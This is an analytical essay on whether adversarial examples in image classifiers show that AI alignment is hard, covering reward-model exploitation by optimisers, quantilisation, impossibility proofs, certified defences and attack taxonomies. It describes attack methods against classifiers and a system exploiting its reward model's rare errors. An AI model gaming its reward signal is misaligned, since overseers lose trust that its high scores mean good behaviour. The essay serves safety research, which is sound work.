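A MIRI researcher explains in *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* that assuming an adversary in mathematics means requiring something to hold in all cases instead of on average. The essay takes its examples mostly from decision theory and does not argue from attacks on image classifiers. So the case for wanting a guarantee does not depend on adversarial examples, which are evidence only about whether anyone can provide one. Christiano's distinction between malign and benign failures weakens the argument in a different way, because a guarantee that a system will never turn its abilities against people is narrower than a guarantee that it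 will never make a mistake.

The argument about the optimiser is that a search for high scores can favour a reward model's rare errors. It doesn't depend on an outside attacker or a limit on pixel changes. Suppose a reward model scores a million possible plans and is right about all but 100, which are harmful but get perfect scores. Only one other plan gets a perfect score, and it deserves it. A plan chosen at random from the million has a one in 10,000 chance of being one of the harmful 100. But if the system chooses at random among the 101 plans with perfect scores, it will pick a harmful one about 99% of the time, even though the reward model is 99.99% accurate.

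The result depends on how thoroughly the system searches. Taylor and colleagues discuss a milder method called quantilisation, in which the system picks at random from, for example, the best-scoring 1% of its options. Here that means 10,000 plans, of which 100 are harmful, so the risk falls from 99% to 1%. The chance of picking the one truly excellent plan also falls, to one in 10,000. Taylor and colleagues thought the main difficulty was choosing the initial set of options, because a random option from it has to be safe and the best 1% have to be good enough to do the job.

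It also depends on whether the system has the ability and the incentive to exploit the score. FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) rates a range of alignment approaches on these two questions, looking at the "helper" systems that help align a main system. By these ratings, which FAR AI calls subjective, all of the approaches carry some risk of exploitation and many carry a high risk.

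The argument about wrong concepts starts from the fact that a network can get the right answers for a reason nobody intended. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues about a classifier in his laboratory that identified types of bug on microscope slides very accurately. It was relying on the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied because the laboratory had prepared the slides for different types on different days. Adversarial examples suggest that a network could be relying on similarly unintended features even when it does well on ordinary test images.

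Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Taylor's co-authors, used the argument in an exchange with Christiano in 2018. He expected gradient descent to produce functions that mostly do what the trainers want but have "weird squiggles", inputs that look typical and still get the wrong response. He saw adversarial examples as the squiggles of current networks, and he did not think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. He thought a powerful system would make the problem worse because its search for ways to reach a goal would keep producing unusual inputs.

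Christiano thought it more likely that getting every altered image right takes a larger network and more data than getting most of them right. He expected adversarial training to work with enough of both. If he was right, the errors show that a network is too small for the task, rather than that it has learned the wrong concept. He also pointed out that developers can keep training a system on the unusual inputs it produces. He saw a greater than one-in-three chance that alignment has solutions that keep working as AI improves, and took Yudkowsky to be more than 90% confident that it doesn't.

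The last argument treats work on image classifiers as practice for alignment. In February 2017, Goodfellow and five co-authors wrote in an OpenAI article that adversarial examples give researchers "some traction on AI safety". Researchers in that field usually worried about how to control systems much more intelligent than people, which nobody could yet test. Adversarial examples showed that even simple algorithms already behave in ways their designers don't intend, and researchers could start working on them immediately.

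The article gives two reasons why the problem is hard. First, nobody has a good theory of the solutions an attacker's search can find, so it isn't easy to prove that a defence rules them out. Second, a robust model has to give good outputs for every possible input, not only for the small share it usually receives. The article ends by inviting more people to work on the problem. The pessimistic version of the argument came from using the lack of progress to predict future progress.

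That forecast assumes that future systems will resemble present ones and that robust classification is easier than alignment. In his 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor called it plausible that artificial general intelligence would share many qualities with the machine learning of the day. Robust classification is easier in that people know the right answers and can keep trying. But in his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano described one way in which it may be harder. A robust classifier has to put the whole boundary between cat and dog in the right place, while a system that only has to avoid catastrophe can refuse many harmless actions to stay clear of the disastrous ones. How cautious the system can be depends on its task. When the task is as large as preventing a nuclear war, avoiding catastrophe is part of almost every decision, and a system that kept well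 away from anything risky might not be able to do it.

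## Is worst-case robustness impossible, or only hard?

The claim that nobody can guarantee a learned system's behaviour would be much stronger with a proof that no such guarantee can exist. In 2018, while new attacks were breaking one defence after another, several groups looked for such a proof. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much training data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers haven't found the right method yet. Only the first would make robustness impossible, but the second or third could still make it unachievable in practice.

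### Errors on a sphere

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), often cited as *Adversarial Spheres*, studied an artificial task simple enough to analyse exactly. Two spheres in 500-dimensional space share a centre, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3, and a network has to tell which sphere a given point lies on.

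A network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Gilmer and colleagues then ran a gradient search that moved points along their own sphere, so the correct answer could not change. On the inner sphere, the search found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from randomly chosen points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

The reason is that in many dimensions nearly all of a sphere lies close to its equator, whichever direction one calls north. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the sphere wrong. Its mistakes are as far as possible from everything else if they form a cap around one pole, but a cap with 1% of the area reaches down almost to the equator, so most points are close to its edge. For this most favourable arrangement, the average distance from a random point to the nearest mistake is roughly

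$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where μ is the share of the sphere that the classifier gets wrong and *n* is the number of dimensions. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With μ at 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and √500 is 22.4, which gives about 0.10.

| Share of the sphere misclassified | Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) | Average distance to the nearest mistake, at most about |
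|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 0.14 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 0.21 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 0.27 |

Two random points on the same sphere are about 1.41 apart. Cutting the error rate 10,000-fold, from 1% to one in a million, only doubles the distance from a typical point to the nearest error. The limit on this distance applies to every classifier with the same error rate, whatever its design.

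It doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no mistakes, and Bubeck and colleagues point out that one is easy to build for this task, since it only has to measure how far the input is from the centre. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a perfect classifier, using a simple network whose units square their inputs. When they limited the same network to a million training points, it still made no mistakes in testing, but most of the 500 numbers that set the shape of its boundary were wrong. These errors cancelled out on ordinary points, but an attacker could choose a direction in which they didn't.

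They then started the network from a perfect solution and continued ordinary training. Its average loss kept falling, but adversarial examples returned within 1,000 steps. Training that improves average performance can therefore destroy a worst-case guarantee the network already had.

Unlike points on a sphere, real images don't vary equally in all directions. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of errors that contains 1% of the images, yet the average image is 6.59 away from it. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the nearest error was on average 1.3 away, so the geometry left plenty of room for improvement. They add that even if a limit like the one for spheres held for real images, it would only mean that better robustness requires fewer ordinary errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry,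 not a proof about real images.

A related result in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) needs no assumption about photographs, because it relies on random noise that the experimenter adds to them. If a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies of a photograph wrong, a typical noisy copy is at most 2.33 standard deviations of the noise away from an image the classifier gets wrong. A classifier that sometimes fails on noisy photographs must therefore also have adversarial examples near them.

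### Classes that fill the space

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a limit for pictures whose *n* values each lie between 0 and 1, so that every possible picture is a point in an *n*-dimensional cube. For at least one class, a random picture is either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of a mistake with a probability of at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

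*U* measures how concentrated the class is. It is 1 if the class is spread evenly over the whole cube and higher if its pictures are concentrated in a small part of the cube. If two classes each fill half the cube evenly, *U* is 2 for each, and with ε = 1 the formula gives more than 99.9%. In a cube with as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 picture, two random points are about 23 apart, and a distance of 1 can mean changing every colour value by less than 5 steps out of 255.

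The assumption that *U* is small is doubtful for photographs. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so photographs occupy a tiny part of the cube, and *U* may be too large for the limit to be useful. Shafahi and colleagues admit that nobody can know the exact distribution of real images. The formula is also weak for L-infinity changes. At the usual maximum change of 8/255, it gives a negative probability even when *U* is 1, and a tighter version helps only if a class takes up a small share of the cube.

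Shafahi and colleagues also showed that a larger picture isn't automatically harder to defend. If you enlarge a digit by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, the change needed to fool the best possible classifier grows in proportion. They compared classifiers for enlarged digits and for CIFAR-10 pictures, which are about the same size (3,136 and 3,072 values). The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, even after adversarial training. The researchers attribute much of the difference to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 pictures. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the dataset, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance, though they suspect that the limits for complex images are worse than people expect.

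People seem to be a counterexample to any claim that no robust classifier of photographs exists, because they label photographs well and changes of this size rarely seem to fool them. Bubeck and colleagues make this reply to a similar theorem, which treats pictures as the output of a smooth function of random numbers. If people are robust, real pictures probably change so sharply with those numbers that the theorem's limit is too loose to matter. The reply is strong but not conclusive, since nobody can run a white-box attack on a brain. FAR AI suggests that people may have adversarial examples too, which are harder to find because experiments on people are expensive.

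*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) also uses geometry to prove that several kinds of image network have adversarial examples when their weights are random, as they are before training. The proof leaves open whether training can remove them.

### More data or more computation

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) considers two classes that form round clouds of points in *d* dimensions. The clouds' centres are opposite each other, with coordinates of about 1 in size, and each coordinate of a point also contains random noise of about *d*^(1/4). A learner can still classify new points with 99% accuracy after seeing a single example, by using that example's coordinates as the weights of a linear classifier.

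The noise in those weights mostly cancels out on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make it add up, just as small changes to many pixels add up in the linear explanation of adversarial examples. The useful signal is about *d*, while the attacker's shift is about ε × *d* × *d*^(1/4). Averaging *N* examples divides the noise in the weights by √*N*, so the signal exceeds the shift once *N* is larger than roughly ε²√*d*. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. For a fixed ε, the amount of data needed grows with √*d*, up to constants that the proof leaves open. For a CIFAR-10 picture √*d* is 55, and for an ImageNet one it is 388.

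Photographs don't form two round clouds like the data in the first model, and a different kind of data can remove the problem. In a second model, every coordinate is either −1 or 1, and rounding each value to the nearer of the two undoes any small attack. Handwritten digits are close to this case because most of their pixels are nearly black or white. CIFAR-10 looks more like the first model. An adversarially trained network classified nearly all of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test images. A later survey, *It Is All About Data* (2023), reports that the amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the distribution.

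Bubeck and colleagues doubt that a lack of data is the main obstacle to robustness. They proved that, for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited time can find one from relatively few examples. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers, because each example rules out many bad ones.

Their main result concerns the time needed to learn a robust classifier. They built a task where the two classes differ in an obvious way, which a simple linear rule can use but a small change can hide. The classes also differ by much more in a few randomly chosen directions, but there the averages of both look almost like those of ordinary noise. A learner that can measure only averages, as is true of most standard methods including gradient descent, needs a number of measurements that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.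 Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved a similar result in a follow-up, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, under a standard cryptographic assumption. In their new task, a robust classifier exists that tolerates changes about as large as the inputs themselves, but no efficient method can learn it.

Both tasks are artificial, and neither paper shows that the difference between a cat and a dog is hidden in photographs in this way. Human vision shows at most that a robust classifier exists and that a brain can run it. It is little evidence of how hard it is to learn one from labelled pictures, since the people in such comparisons already have the benefit of evolution and years of seeing.

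### A price in accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which the most accurate features are fragile. Each input has one sturdy feature, equal to 1 or −1, that matches the correct label 95% of the time, and many weak features, each mostly noise with a slight lean towards the correct label. With 10,000 weak features and a lean of 0.03, their average gives the right answer more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label reverses the lean, and the average is then right less than 1% of the time. The same attack hardly affects the sturdy feature.

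In this task, a classifier's robust accuracy provably cannot exceed 19 times its ordinary error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the sturdy feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. More data doesn't help, because the limit comes from the task itself.

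Results on real datasets partly fit this picture. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when there are few training examples but lowers it on the full datasets. They respond to the objection that people are both accurate and robust by saying that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile clues that people ignore. They add that even where an accurate and robust classifier exists, a network may still rely on fragile features and lose accuracy when adversarial training stops it from using them.

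The theorem helps explain why robustness reduces accuracy, but not why robustness is still so incomplete. In the artificial task, a classifier that gives up four points of clean accuracy reaches 95% robust accuracy. The robust CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's comparison gave up about eight points on average, and even the best failed on about a quarter of the attacked images.

These results don't settle whether robustness is attainable. In 2023, FAR AI gave a subjective probability of 20% that researchers will solve the problem before AI transforms society, 45% that they will solve it afterwards, and 35% that nobody ever will. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, which is a much lower standard than making no mistakes.

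### Proofs for single pictures

Certified defences already provide small guarantees. One method tracks all the allowed changes to a picture through the network, layer by layer, and calculates a region that must contain every possible output. If every point in the region gives the same label, no allowed change can alter the answer. Calculating the exact region takes too long for large networks, so most methods calculate a larger, simpler one and can therefore fail to certify a network that is robust.

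Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided analysing the network's layers altogether. Their method makes many copies of the picture, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, has an ordinary classifier label them all, and returns the most common label. If an attacker changes the original picture slightly, the cloud of noisy copies moves slightly too. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote can't change by more than a known amount. No L2 change smaller than the following radius can alter the winner:

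$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*_A is the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label, and *p*_B is the probability of the runner-up. Suppose σ is 0.5, *p*_A is 0.99 and *p*_B is 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, so the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. When *p*_B is unknown, *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) notes that one can use 1 − *p*_A instead, which gives a safe radius that is sometimes smaller than necessary.

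A program estimates these probabilities from a finite number of noisy copies, so each certificate has a small, controlled chance of being wrong. Adding more noise can give a larger radius, but it also makes the pictures harder to classify. Classifying the noisy copies more accurately increases the radius only slowly. Raising *p*_A from 99% to 99.9999% only doubles it, because the radius depends on *p*_A through the same function that explains why even rare errors are close on a sphere.

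A radius of 1.16 is small. Shifting every colour value in an ImageNet picture by one step out of 255 produces a change of about 1.52, which this certificate doesn't cover.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images as correctly classified at a radius of 0.5, and reported that no other certified defence had been shown to work on ImageNet. *DensePure* (2022) improved on this by using a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise, to clean up the noisy copies before classifying them. FAR AI cites certified accuracies for DensePure of 77.8% at the smaller of two distances and 54.6% at the larger. Later methods may have passed these 2022 figures.

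FAR AI gives the two distances as 0.5/255 and 1.5/255, which is almost certainly a mistake for 0.5 and 1.5. *DensePure* used noise levels from 0.25 to 1.0, and even at the lowest level, a radius of 0.5/255 would require only 50.3% of the noisy copies to agree. Cohen and colleagues write their radius of 0.5 as 127/255. The correction makes the guarantee 255 times larger, but FAR AI's complaint that it covers only invisible changes still largely holds, because a change of 1.5 spread evenly over an ImageNet picture moves each pixel value by about one step out of 255.

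### No formula for "acts as intended"

A certificate of this kind proves that the network's answer stays the same near a particular image, but not that the answer is right. For example, a classifier that calls everything a cat would have a certificate of unlimited size for every image. Certified accuracy is informative because people have labelled the test images and a small enough change should leave their labels correct, though critics question how much these limits on pixel changes matter.

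To prove that an AI system acts as its developers intend, someone would first have to define that property in a form a computer can check on every input. With pictures, a human label for one image also applies to all the images close to it, but most situations an AI system might face have no such label nearby. Similar inputs can also call for opposite actions. For example, adding "not" to an instruction changes only a few letters but reverses the instruction.

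Developers can still prove narrower things, such as that a program never writes to a protected file. A more ambitious idea is to train a slow, careful model of what a human overseer would approve, then prove that a faster system always behaves acceptably by that model's standard. The fast system would then be reliable if the slow model is, but somebody would still have to show that the slow model is right. Proving this about the fast system might also require running the slow model far more often than training does. The extra computation could be manageable if the standard is easy to satisfy by a wide margin.

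This difficulty would remain even if researchers solved adversarial examples for images. It is therefore a better reason than the broken defences to doubt that anyone can prove a powerful system aligned, though it doesn't show that such a system would misbehave.

### An argument from dimension

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) draws an explicit lesson for alignment from the geometry of image classifiers. Fort also helped design the ensemble defence that others largely broke in 2024. The paper studies what it calls a network's perceptual manifold for a class, which is the set of all inputs the network assigns to that class with high confidence, usually above 90%. The manifold for "cat" includes photographs of cats and a vast number of pictures that look like noise to people.

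To sample from this set, Salvatore and colleagues start with a picture of random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident that it shows a cat. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. Their main measure, the participation ratio, is

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. It equals 1 if the samples all lie along one line, and equals the total number of dimensions if they vary equally in every direction.

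For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the result was about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of one class, it was about 10, or about 20 by a second measure. For CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, the result was more than 135,000 out of 150,528, and it was about the same when a string of gibberish replaced the description. Salvatore and colleagues argue that if the images a network classifies as cats fill almost all of image space, every picture of a dog must be close to one of them.

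They tested this idea on 18 networks. The more robust networks had sets with fewer dimensions, as few as about 250, and random pictures were farther from those sets. Most images sampled from the sets still looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks looked like a horse, a dog or a deer. They conclude that networks can't become robust until these sets are about as low-dimensional as human concepts.

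The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks because it is only a correlation. Adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robustness without one causing the other, and Salvatore and colleagues didn't reduce the dimension directly to see whether robustness rose. The sampling method also builds in part of the result. Random noise varies equally in every direction, so its participation ratio is close to 3,072 before the search begins. In an easily fooled network, the search barely has to change the noise, so the samples stay almost as spread out as they were at the start. The measured dimension may therefore largely measure how easily the network is fooled. The researchers did find that distances from real photographs follow the same pattern as distances from noise, which makes the pattern more relevant but doesn't separate cause from effect.

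The comparison with people is also uneven. It compares every image that a network would classify as a cat with a collection of cat photographs, although people also recognise cats in drawings and in photographs with added noise.

The paper's mathematical model, which treats each set as an ellipsoid, doesn't close the gap either. As the dimension rises to its maximum, the distance from a random picture falls from about 22 to about 7 (from about 500 to about 50 when squared), but an attacker limited to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can move a picture by at most 1.74.

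Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a warm-up problem for alignment. They warn that getting an AI system to behave well over an exponentially large space of texts and images may be even harder than the image problem, which researchers have failed to solve for over a decade. But a huge number of possible inputs doesn't by itself make correct behaviour impossible. In the two-spheres task, a rule that measures distance from the centre is right at every point in 500 dimensions. With enough data and a suitable network, ordinary training could also find a rule that makes no mistakes. Nobody yet knows what the equivalent would be for human intentions.

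## Is robustness to small pixel changes the wrong test?

Nearly all the defences, limits and certificates described so far concern an attacker who starts from a given photograph and may change it only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attackers would face these restrictions, and found none. Goodfellow was one of the five authors, although his 2014 paper had established the usual way of scoring classifiers against such restricted attackers.

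If the standard test doesn't match how people attack image classifiers, failing it may be weak evidence about how hard it is to align AI systems that nobody is attacking with pixel changes.

### Attackers who don't need to hide

Gilmer and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker is free to submit.

| Kind of attack | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so slightly that nobody can tell | None found |
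| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems normal to a person | Wearing a disguise past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that delivers a certain message or function | Spam, or malware that still works |
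| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

In the pay-per-view case, a pirate streams a boxing match to people who haven't paid, and an automated system looks for copies to shut down. The pirate has to show that particular match, but viewers will put up with a cropped picture, a wide border or a film of somebody's television screen, so the changes can be obvious. Pirates already use tricks like these, and a test that limits changes to 8/255 on each colour value would exclude them all.

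Defence papers more often mentioned a stop sign altered to fool self-driving cars. Someone who wants to cause a crash can instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every network. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with a missing sign anyway.

The simplest attack is to send a classifier unmodified pictures until it gets one wrong. This works on any classifier that makes mistakes, and often works better on robust ones because they tend to be less accurate on unmodified pictures. It succeeds more than twice as often against the robust CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues as against the same design with ordinary training.

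Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how to weigh this, and the paper includes his view separately. He thought researchers should estimate how often an attacker will be present. If a share *p* of the inputs comes from an attacker who keeps to the limit, a network's overall accuracy is

$$(1-p)\times \text{clean accuracy} + p \times \text{robust accuracy}.$$

The robust network has a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8%, compared with 95.2% and roughly zero for the ordinary network. The robust network therefore has the higher overall accuracy once more than about 15% of inputs are attacked. The paper also reproduces a comparison for a different defence, in which the threshold was 7.1%. This calculation makes sense for a spam filter, where errors are frequent and do little harm, but it is much less useful for a system that could cause a catastrophe by failing once.

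### Harmless changes outside the limit

Lp norms are also a poor measure of how different two images look to people. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but for most photographs it is a large change under any Lp norm. A network can therefore resist every change within the norm limit and still fail on one outside it that people would barely notice.

Gilmer and colleagues showed this on the adversarially trained digit network by Mądry and colleagues. Many researchers had tried to break that network within its limit of 0.3 per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and none had succeeded. The new attack could change the background by any amount but left the digit and a narrow margin around it untouched. Accuracy fell to 0%, although a person could still read the digits. A cruder attack, which needed no access to the network's weights, drew a line across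 the picture at a random angle. It took a median of six tries to find an error.

### Changes inside the limit that matter

The limit on pixel changes can also be too loose. Some changes within the limit alter what the picture shows, so a network that keeps its original answer is wrong. An attack that uses such changes to exploit a network that is too insensitive to its input is called an invariance attack.

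Ordinary networks already ignore some large changes to a picture. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) describes an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards. It turns a picture into 1,000 class scores and a large set of leftover numbers that don't affect the classification. The researchers combined the scores from one picture with the leftover numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. The classifier was about as accurate as several standard ones, and a gradient search found pictures that fooled a standard network in a similar way.

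Those changes had no size limit. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that invariance attacks also work within the usual size limits, and that classifiers trained to resist Lp changes are more vulnerable to these attacks than undefended classifiers.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account. In one of its examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and a network that has learned to ignore changes to that many pixels still labels it 3.

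Their goldfinch example shows why choosing a better limit doesn't solve the problem. They made two altered copies of a photograph of a goldfinch, both at an L2 distance of 19 from the original. One has random noise too faint to see, and in the other a pineapple has replaced the bird. With a limit of 19 or more, a perfectly robust network has to label the pineapple a goldfinch. With a lower limit, a network can pass the test and still misclassify the noisy copy.

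A better measure of distance is also hard to find. It would have to put every picture of a goldfinch closer to a given goldfinch than any picture of something else. Anyone with such a measure could classify every new picture correctly by comparing it with one labelled picture from each class and choosing the label of the closest. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing the right distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

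### A correct proof of the wrong property

Huan Zhang and co-workers built a certified defence, a network proven to label 87% of test digits correctly under any change that moved no pixel by more than 0.4. A change of that size can fade a white stroke to light grey and add a new stroke in darker grey. One of Tramèr's team altered 50 digits by hand within such limits, and 40 people helped label the altered digits. For 88% of the hand-altered digits at the 0.4 limit, at least 70% of the people who judged the digit agreed on a new label. The certified network's label matched people's on only 12% of the hand-altered digits. On 100 digits altered by a program, the network still gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only about 60% of the time.

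The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network would give the same answer across a region where the right answer changes. The designers had made the network meet a measurable standard so thoroughly that it no longer served the standard's purpose. Alignment researchers worry about the same mistake, which they call over-optimisation. Gilmer and colleagues describe adversarial robustness as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.

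A network can learn this excessive tolerance because simple clues work well on such a tidy collection of digits. For example, a large number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign that a digit is an 8, and a white pixel dimmed by 0.4 is still fairly bright. A network that relies on such clues does well on the test set and withstands large changes, but it misses a new stroke that turns one digit into another. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits helped, but networks trained to tolerate large changes still did worse against invariance attacks than undefended networks.

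Even given these results, most of the best network's failures on CIFAR-10 at the usual limit of 8/255 are probably real mistakes, because most pictures altered within that limit still show what they showed before. Tramèr and colleagues used digits because they were the only images for which anyone had built networks that withstand large changes. For other pictures, the examples they cite involve changes well above 8/255. A change of 16/255 can make a photograph of a cat look like a shower-curtain print, and changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10.

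### A contest without a size limit

In 2018, researchers began to propose tests with no limit on the size of the change. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used a generative model to make deceptive pictures from scratch. That September, Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, announced a public contest in which attackers could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle.

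*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018), which Goodfellow and Christiano co-wrote, sets out the rules of the contest. A defending classifier labels each picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers get its code and weights and may use any picture, including photographs, 3D renderings and collages, as long as a panel of people unanimously agrees on what it shows. A single confident mistake breaks the defence. The classifier can't abstain every time, because it has to label at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures correctly. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money.

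This contest resembles alignment more than the standard test does because it allows a model to abstain. Like Christiano's system that only has to avoid catastrophe, the model can be too cautious with little penalty, but it fails completely if it makes a confident error.

The *unrestricted adversarial examples* project page lists the results of the organisers' warm-up round, which used three fixed attacks. Each network could abstain on 20% of the pictures. An ordinary ImageNet network got 92.2% right under an attack that shifted and rotated the pictures, but only 1.6% and 4.0% under two attacks that made limited pixel changes. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a network that scored 100% against all three.

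That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the defenders knew the attacks in advance. Brown and colleagues had warned that some defences would do well in the warm-up only because their designers had tailored them to those attacks. In the main contest, attackers were meant to study each defence and adapt to it.

The contest seems never to have opened. In an April 2020 status note preserved by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the organisers wrote that they were checking Qin and Uesato's entry and preparing to launch. Ecosyste.ms and a December 2025 record on Good First Issue both date the last change to the project's code to September 2020. So the contest never established whether a classifier could reliably tell birds from bicycles when attackers could choose any clear picture.

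In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues called for research on changes that people can see and on attacks whose form the defender doesn't know in advance. They accepted that simplified problems help progress but warned against concentrating too heavily on any one of them. Malware, for example, only has to get past the detector and doesn't have to look almost identical to a harmless program. They also wanted researchers to study defenders with more realistic advantages, such as several cameras whose pictures can be compared, or a defence that adapts while in use.

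Researchers were still testing robustness to small pixel changes in 2026, when Bunzel's survey compared classifiers at the same size limit that Mądry and colleagues had used in 2017. Attacks with no size limit also became a major subject of research, but mostly on chatbots, where a jailbreak (an input that makes a chatbot produce what it was trained to refuse) can be any text.

### If researchers can't solve the easy version

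People who see adversarial examples as a warning about alignment can accept most of these criticisms. Goodfellow himself had said in 2017 that changes within the L-infinity limit were not the real problem.

The purpose of the limit was to make testing easier. A small enough change leaves a picture's label correct, so researchers can test a classifier on vast numbers of new pictures without asking anyone to label them. There is no comparable shortcut for pictures outside the limit. Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended this as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems.

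Pessimists see the lack of a solution as a bad sign for the full problem, in which an attacker may submit any picture. That attacker may also submit a slightly altered photograph, so a classifier that solves the full problem must also resist small changes, provided that they don't change the right answer. If researchers can't build a classifier that resists small changes, they can't build one that resists everything. The extra freedom that critics say real attackers have only makes the full problem harder.

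The partial successes aren't very reassuring either, because the best defense against small changes is to train on them, and the resulting robustness hasn't carried over to other attacks. The digit network that resisted changes up to the size it was trained on classified no images correctly when the attack altered the background.

Researchers who test robustness on photographs also agree on the correct answers and can try again after every failure, while alignment researchers may have neither advantage. Their repeated failure under easier conditions is a reason to doubt that similar methods will work for alignment.

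### When the toy problem is harder than the real one

Failure on small changes implies failure on the full problem only if the two problems are otherwise the same. The attacker in the standard test has fewer pictures to choose from than a real attacker but often has more power in other ways. Suppose a photo-sharing site uses a classifier to block forbidden pictures.

| | Standard test | Photo-sharing site |
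|---|---|---|
| Pictures the attacker can use | Small changes to a given photograph | Any picture with the forbidden content |
| What the attacker knows | The network's weights | Perhaps only whether the site accepts a picture |
| Number of attempts | Unlimited | Few, if the site bans offenders |
| What the defender can do | Give a label, with no later correction | Ask a person, act on users' complaints, retrain the classifier |

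The site's task is harder in the first row and easier in the other three, so a defender could fail the standard test with an adequate filter or pass it with a useless one.

The number of attempts alone can greatly change an attacker's chance of success. The random-line attack on digits needed a median of six tries. If every try had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 11%, because six failures in a row would then have a probability of one half. An attacker with unlimited tries is almost certain to succeed, but one banned after the first failure would succeed only about 11% of the time. A filter with that failure rate would still be poor, and a banned attacker might open another account, but the risk is much lower than the near-certainty the standard test would show.

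Defenders can also make a classifier's errors matter less. A voice assistant could notify its owner whenever it receives a command, so the owner would notice a command hidden in a television advertisement. The iPhone's face unlock checks a depth map and a heat map as well as a photograph. Gilmer and colleagues recommend considering such measures when judging how serious a threat is, because the defender may not need to secure the classifier itself.

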